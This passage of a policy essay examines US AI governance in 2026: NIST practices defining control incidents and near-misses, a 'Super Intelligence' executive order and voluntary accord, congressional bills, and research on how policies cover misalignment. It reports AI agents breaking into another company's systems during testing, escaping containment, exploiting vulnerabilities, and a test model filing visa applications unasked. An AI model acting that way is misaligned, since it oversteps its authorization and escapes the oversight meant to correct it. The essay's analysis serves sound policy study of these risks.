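Near-misses can give a laboratory evidence to act on before anyone is hurt. Suppose it has one control incident for every 50 near-misses over the long run. If it records 20 near-misses and no incidents this year, a list of incidents makes the year look perfectly safe, but the near-misses suggest an underlying rate of 0.4 incidents a year (20/50), or one every two and a half years.

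### What the practices add to NIST's earlier guidance

| | 2023 framework | 2024 generative AI profile | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent oversteps without being told to | Covered only as a deviation from intended function | No category | Defined as a control incident |
| Evidence | Mostly past events | An existing evidence base | Incidents and near-misses |
| Main setting | The whole life of any AI system | Generative AI | Training and evaluation of highly capable agents |
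| After something goes wrong | Switch the system off and recover | Disclose incidents | Respond, recover, and tell affected parties, the government and the public |

NIST's earlier documents already included many of the procedures for dealing with incidents, but they had no name for an agent that exceeds its instructions on its own.

The agencies also describe the danger as current. They advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This change came only after harm had occurred, but it was consistent with NIST's 2024 rule about evidence, since NIST now had evidence from real incidents.

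The practices apply mainly to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. This is a reasonable place to start, because the break-ins happened during training and testing, and rules that take effect when a product goes on sale don't cover those stages. The practices are less useful to a business that buys an agent to handle its invoices.

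None of the ten headings concerns the training that led an agent to overstep. The only practice in the recovery stage is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming the agent's activity. A laboratory whose agents had escaped twice could strengthen containment and restart them each time. Someone should also ask whether to restart them at all. NIST raised that question in its 2023 sentence about stopping development, but gave no test for answering it.

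Nothing obliges a company to follow the practices, including the one on notifying the government.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across federal government communications. Under a clause quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old term in any applicable setting. Laws and documents already issued keep their wording.

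*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's reasons, which are that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that they create "limitless opportunities" for Americans. These reasons concern power and benefits and do not mention danger.

The order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) but kept the existing legal definition, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). SI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives", so the US government's term includes spam filters.

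The name is plainly hype when applied to a spam filter. It is less exaggerated for agents that can break into another company without being asked, and these agents can do far more than the first AI programs could, as the order says. But one name can't accurately describe both spam filters and these agents, and no evidence could support "limitless".

The name also conflicts with the usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is intelligence beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in that sense when he warned that people would struggle to control systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders did too when he called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the federal definition, Sanders's ban would also cover spam filters. Officials who want to discuss systems more capable than people now have to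 describe them at length.

Calling AI "super" is consistent with warning about losing control of it, since anyone who believes the name has more reason to worry. Trump came close to this point on 4 December, when he said that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". But the government stated AI's promise as fact in a presidential order binding on every agency, while it set out the danger in voluntary technical guidance.

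Some politicians refused to adopt the name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models that had reached superintelligence or were close to it. Federal agencies mostly complied, but the State and Energy Departments were still using both terms in December.

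### An accord without penalties

The same day, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI. Meta had refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice a year earlier. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the Code, were not among the accord's signatories.

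Mascellino describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

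This short accord is broader in scope than either NIST's framework or its 2024 profile. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company never releases. It includes cyber, biological and chemical threats, and companies are asked to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. It also uses the word "alignment", which NIST had removed from its framework in 2022 and left out of the profile.

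It is much weaker on tolerance, since each company decides what its controls must achieve and how much misalignment is too much. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

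Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hired one on 31 December would meet the hiring deadline even if it received no report for two years. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the standards that auditors will presumably use are due.

Days after the signing, Trump created a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that it adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave the task force 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". When the White House listed the risks of frontier AI in July 2025, it did not mention control.

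The task force's first case fits the agencies' wider definition of an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. If nobody had instructed it to, the model dealt with an outside body without authorization, whether or not it compromised any computer. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so for now the warning depends on existing law and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

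### The case for voluntary measures

The administration's main argument is that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credited American success partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the signing of the industry accord, the vice president made a similar case for working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that new international structures could constrain innovation, and pointed to American work on testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement.

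Voluntary measures are also quick. The companies signed the accord 78 days after the week METR investigated, while the EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after it was proposed. A law drafted in August might have addressed the wrong problem, because METR published its findings only at the end of that month. The three agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out their practices, and guidance is easier to revise than a statute.

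Those are good reasons to begin with voluntary measures, but weaker ones for relying on them alone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, was more hopeful, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require work with the government and others.

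The difficulty is that a company bears only part of the harm it may cause. Suppose a laboratory could pause a training run at a cost of $50 million, and the pause would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident by ten percentage points. If the laboratory would pay for a fifth of the damage and outsiders for the rest:

- Benefit to everyone: 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million
- Benefit to the laboratory: 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million

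Society gains twice what the pause costs, but the laboratory loses $30 million by pausing. A conscientious company might pause anyway, but a voluntary system depends on every company pausing, including those whose competitors don't. Making the laboratory pay for all the damage would change its calculation without requiring a regulator to judge each training run.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to the newsletter Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would deal with an incident like the one in July:

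- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could block a model under it, but developers would have no common standard to meet beforehand.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like other rules that start at release, it would come too late for a model that does its damage in the laboratory.
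- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face case most closely, because in that case an outsider was harmed by something no person had told the agents to do. Its liability rule would also give laboratories a financial reason to pause. Its weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, when agents are likely to be far more capable. This delay is the strongest practical argument for voluntary measures in the meantime, even for someone who wants the law.

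### A warning in a Chinese party journal

In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

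The American science council described the same kind of self-improvement in 2016 and decided it should have little impact on policy. An essay in a leading Chinese party journal now discusses it as a governance problem, whereas the US practices cover how to contain individual incidents. But the essay is not a rule, and a year earlier Sheehan judged that China's government gave more weight to development than to risk. A Chinese laboratory would learn more from the US practices than from the essay about what to do when an agent escapes.

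### The framework under revision

NIST is still revising the AI Risk Management Framework, and organizations continue to use version 1.0 from 2023. The White House's 2025 instructions for the revision do not mention loss of control, so NIST is free to add it.

The executive order also affects terminology. NIST has already issued version 1.0, so that version can keep the term "AI", but a revised framework would be subject to the order. Wiley warns of complications if federal terms differ from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. For example, a firm might have to explain to its auditors that "SI" in an American document means the same thing as "AI" in an ISO standard.

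The legal definition matters more than the label because a revised framework that adopted the definition would bring back "human-defined objectives", a phrase NIST dropped in 2023. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. A definition that included goals a system acquires in training would fit the October practices much better.

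NIST could also add the practices themselves to its AI framework. The three agencies linked them to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident response guidance, which security teams at AI laboratories already know. A bank or hospital that uses the AI framework may never read the practices. If NIST added control incidents and near-misses to the framework's Map function, those organizations would have to consider, before deploying an agent, what it might do without being told to.

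## What research says about the risks official documents cover and why institutions choose the middle

In 2024 NIST left misalignment off its list of generative AI risks. A year later, Europe's Code of Practice required companies to assess loss of control. Several research groups have counted risks across many documents, and their counts show roughly whether including or omitting such risks is more common.

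### Counting risks in policies

The most detailed list of risks is in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). The researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies that build AI models. They went through every line by hand, deliberately without using a language model, and recorded each risk that a policy explicitly named. They found 314 categories and grouped them into 45 broader ones.

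The broader category closest to loss of control is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which includes letting an AI run something dangerous with no person in the loop. All three governments address it, but only six of the researchers' 13 sets of company policies do so explicitly, whereas all 13 cover harassment and violations of privacy.

This is because the company documents are mostly acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. A company can forbid customers to write malware, but it would be pointless to forbid them to have a misaligned model. The researchers also left out the policies companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, where dangerous capabilities usually come up. That choice was sensible because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with government rules, but it makes the count weak evidence of how seriously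 companies take misalignment.

The researchers found 23 of the broader categories in the EU's AI Act and data protection law, counting the introductory recitals, but only seven came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. The difference shows that it is much easier to name a risk than to make anyone deal with it, although the researchers were writing before the Code of Practice existed.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* includes more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from an archive at CSET. A language model rates how well each document covers 24 kinds of risk. One of these is misalignment, in which AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

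According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks covered by the most documents are security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five covered by the fewest include concentration of power, environmental harm and risks from several agents interacting. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities are in neither group.

These rankings are rough. Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The project's pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET. This was a small test for a tool that then had to classify a thousand. The team also found that the model sometimes marks a risk as covered when the document merely uses the language of governance. For a similar reason, the MIT AI Risk Initiative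 warned readers of an older version, the *AI Governance Map*, not to rely on its high ranking of "governance failure".

### Why a mention is not coverage

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same method to separate passing mentions from real guidance. They scored 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A document got the middle score for a risk if it mentioned the risk briefly but described no measures against it. To get the top score, it had to set out clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

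For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it got the top score. If, for example, 200 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 30 of those described what to do about it, counting mentions would give 29% coverage, but only 4% of the documents would help someone manage the risk. Hung and colleagues found that few documents mentioned multi-agent risks, and those that did seldom went into detail.

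Even the top score measures how much attention a risk gets, not how well people are protected from it. A bill that Congress never passed counts as much as a law. The archive leaves out general fraud laws because they are not about AI, though they apply to fraud committed with AI. Useful advice can also go uncounted. NIST's 2023 framework gives advice on shutting down misbehaving systems, which would help with a misaligned agent, but someone looking for coverage of misalignment might reasonably give that advice no credit.

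Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable different sectors are to AI risks. Federal documents deal most with public administration, national security, information and scientific services. Finance and healthcare get less attention, though the experts rated both as highly vulnerable. This may be partly because government departments write most about their own work.

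### What state committees left out

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest figures on misalignment. The researchers read all the reports they could find by state AI committees, which covered 18 US states, and compared them with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. They counted any explicit mention of a risk, however brief.

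| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Multi-agent risk | 3% | 0% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
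| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

(For cyberattacks and weapons, the text of the study gives 13% instead of 16%. The higher figure fits three reports out of 18.)

The zero for misalignment is striking because one sentence would have changed it. But the comparison makes the states look worse than they are, because the research documents are in the repository for classifying risks, while the committees also had to consider jobs, schools and public services. States run police forces and benefit offices, so they have more use for advice on biased software than on training frontier models. This explanation is weaker for California, where several of the leading AI companies are based and whose 2023 report is one of the 18.

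Fifteen of the committees gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, and they commonly described their aim as the best balance between benefits and risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how fully it discussed AI's benefits in an area and up to two for the risks. The highest possible total for each was 36. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21, and in health the scores were 23 and 17. The committees found benefits for agriculture but no risks.

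Giving benefits more space than risks may be justified, since the benefits may be larger. But some committees seem to have used two standards of evidence. New Jersey's committee rejected waiting until people understood generative AI better, on the grounds that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Vermont's asked for immediate investment to capture the economic benefits, but recommended no new AI regulations for the time being. A committee willing to spend money on uncertain benefits could also spend some to guard against uncertain harms.

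### Whose interests the middle serves

New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. This suggests that official documents may be moderate because moderation suits companies.

*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) describes how companies could come to decide which risks a rule covers without any conspiracy. Under a risk-based rule, a government sets a goal, and the company decides how to meet it and documents what it did. This makes sense when the company's engineers know far more than the regulator does. But it also lets the company's managers decide what counts as a risk, and to whom. Mulligan and Bamberger warn of a "skewing of public legal norms by private interests", and of procedures that make a company look responsible while doing little for the public.

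An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the related argument that risk management tends to fit the routines of large technology companies and their technical experts. Those routines can filter out the risk information a regulator hoped to get. The Avanade reviewer's warning to NIST about corporate risk registers is a practical example.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that company policies, taken together, name more risks than government policies do. But most of those company policies restrict customers, so a long list places little burden on the company itself. The policies of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu cover more than 90% of the risks in China's rules for generative AI. They leave out unsafe autonomous operation, and under the companies' terms users "bear all risks" of using the service.

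Company influence explains who sets the limits better than it explains which risks are missing. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The Knight essay criticizes official testers in the United States and Britain for copying the industry's habit of testing models for dangerous abilities. If those companies had written NIST's list, it might have given more space to loss of control.

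The essay recommends starting with the harm and examining everything that contributes to it, including people and organizations. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, officials built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. This approach fits the Hugging Face break-in, where the network, the scoring program and the lack of supervision mattered as well as the model. The essay also recommends that organizations using AI assess particular uses instead of systemic risks. That would have helped less with the break-in, because the agents were still being tested and had no customers.

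### Shared visions and public opinion

Oldenburg and Papyshev offer a cultural explanation based on Sheila Jasanoff's "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that technology seems to make possible and that institutions help sustain. They compared texts from their three camps on the future each camp wants, whose interests it puts first, how it sees technology, and how much choice it thinks people have. They argue that all three camps treat the course of AI as largely fixed, which narrows the options governments consider, and they recommend a more pragmatic approach.

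Three manifestos can't show what persuades officials, and "fixed" doesn't quite describe how two of them present the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse it, which implies that both think the future can still be changed.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once a government has invested in that future and promised it to voters, it needs the investment to pay off. The American state committees also wrote as if AI's spread were unavoidable, and hardly considered slowing or refusing it. An official who starts from that assumption can take a middle position between fast and careful adoption and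 sincerely call it balanced, without having considered whether some systems should be adopted at all.

Officials may also be following the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that American surveys consistently find more concern than excitement about AI. But many people choose "equally excited and concerned" when a survey offers that option. A politician who says the same thing shares a view with many voters, though voters' mixed feelings are not evidence about what an AI agent will do.

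### The comparison with climate science

Scientists have their own reasons for moderation. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and skepticism, and they usually demand more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones. If they all do this, the profession will underestimate some dangers, even if nobody intends to mislead.

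The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. Those figures left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists didn't understand such changes well enough. The report explained this, but a planner who used only the figures would have prepared as if these changes would add nothing to the rise. NIST's evidence rule for generative AI had a similar effect on the treatment of misalignment.

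Journalists can also mislead people by trying to be fair. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Most climate scientists had accepted the human contribution by then, so equal attention gave readers a false picture of the science.

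It is hard to tell whether officials have made both mistakes about AI. Brysse and colleagues could check climate predictions against measured temperatures and sea levels, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to compare with official forecasts. AI researchers have also often been too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was about chess, so a cautious forecast about AI may come from the same professional habit or may be right.

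False balance also requires one side to have much better evidence. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so an official who reports both views is describing the debate accurately. But an official would be making the newspapers' mistake if, after the summer of 2026, they gave equal weight to "yes" and "no" on the narrower question of whether AI agents ever break out of their restrictions without being told to.

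Commercial pressures also differ between climate science and AI. Oil companies had an interest in making their product seem harmless, whereas AI companies may benefit from warnings that make their models sound powerful, though they may lose from those that lead to regulation. AI researchers who don't want to sound like company advertisements therefore have another reason to avoid dramatic language, one that most climate scientists never had.

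### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks moderation is the wrong instinct for very large harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price used to help run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, but the principle doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

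How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. An emergency room tests many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending one home with a heart attack is much worse than running some unnecessary tests. A criminal court accepts the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Both approaches are sensible, and neither takes a middle position. If dismissing a real risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating a false one, then dismissing the risk requires much stronger evidence than investigating it.

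Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to justify dismissing warnings from leading researchers. He compares their attitude with NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that seals on the rockets could fail in the cold, but NASA officials pressed for a launch. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while the agency's own engineers estimated the actual chance at around 1 in 100.

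Price suggests basing a limit for AI risk on commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He considers this a crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

Expert estimates are far above Price's limit. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is 500,000 times the limit. Even if the researchers overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit.

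The calculation is less exact than it looks because it compares an aviation figure for one flight with a survey figure for a whole technology. It isn't clear what would count as a single "flight" for AI. It could be a year of development or the release of one model, and the acceptable total depends on which is used. The 5% also summarizes opinions about something that has never happened. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough judgments, as they did for *Challenger*. That is a good reason to use them, but they may still be inaccurate.

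### When a small probability can justify anything

The usual objection to arguments like Price's is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and threatens to kill a billion people by magic if she refuses. She thinks there is a 1 in 100 million chance that he can do it. The expected toll of refusing is then ten deaths, so by this reasoning she should pay. If she lowers her estimate, he can make a bigger threat. Someone who accepts this reasoning can therefore be persuaded to do almost anything if the invented threat is large enough.

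Price answers that people should rely on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This answers the example of the stranger, but a stronger version of the objection remains, because a policy and its alternative can both lead to extreme outcomes. Suppose strict regulation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe but also some chance of causing one, perhaps by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. Regulation looks wise if that second chance is 1 in 2,000 but dangerous if it is 1 in 500. Nobody can measure either number well enough to tell, so a low threshold for taking risks seriously doesn't settle which policy is safer.

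The objection is weaker against the claim that governments should investigate. A team that tests whether agents obey shutdown commands is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its results could improve both guesses. Unlike the mugger's threat, warnings about AI can also be partly tested. Researchers can check parts of the path to disaster, such as whether models cheat or get around restrictions, and the results make the warnings more or less credible.

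Price's principle therefore supports including loss of control in official risk lists and funding research on it, but gives much weaker support to any particular law. Applied to Bengio's evidence dilemma, the principle is a reason to start looking for evidence now, but it doesn't establish how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The *Nature* editors also argued, as the House of Lords committee did in 2024, that talk about extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this argument into four claims. Warnings about extinction supposedly increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, help companies steer it towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for systems that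 don't exist yet.

Uuk and colleagues found little support for these claims. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the examples. They show that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction.

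Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea on ordinary people in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause each of several outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

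The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
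|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase in Study 1 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the only result that fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual cutoff. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect didn't reappear in the larger third study, which had no British participants.

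People in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had read. Officials who urge the public to worry less about the apocalypse may be overestimating how much people fear it.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can give two risks a high rating without a trade-off, but a regulator who assigns an engineer to one risk can't use the same hours for the other. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of speeches and lobbying. Ministers could neglect present harms because companies encouraged them to focus on other risks, even if public concern never changed.

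To test that, researchers would have to study budgets, staff and legislation. The MIT map is an easier place to start. If long-term risks crowd out present ones, documents that cover misalignment in detail should contain less about discrimination than similar documents that don't. If documents usually cover both, the Lords committee's worry about distraction would look weaker. Researchers would still have to check whether the people responsible for each risk had the money and staff to address it.
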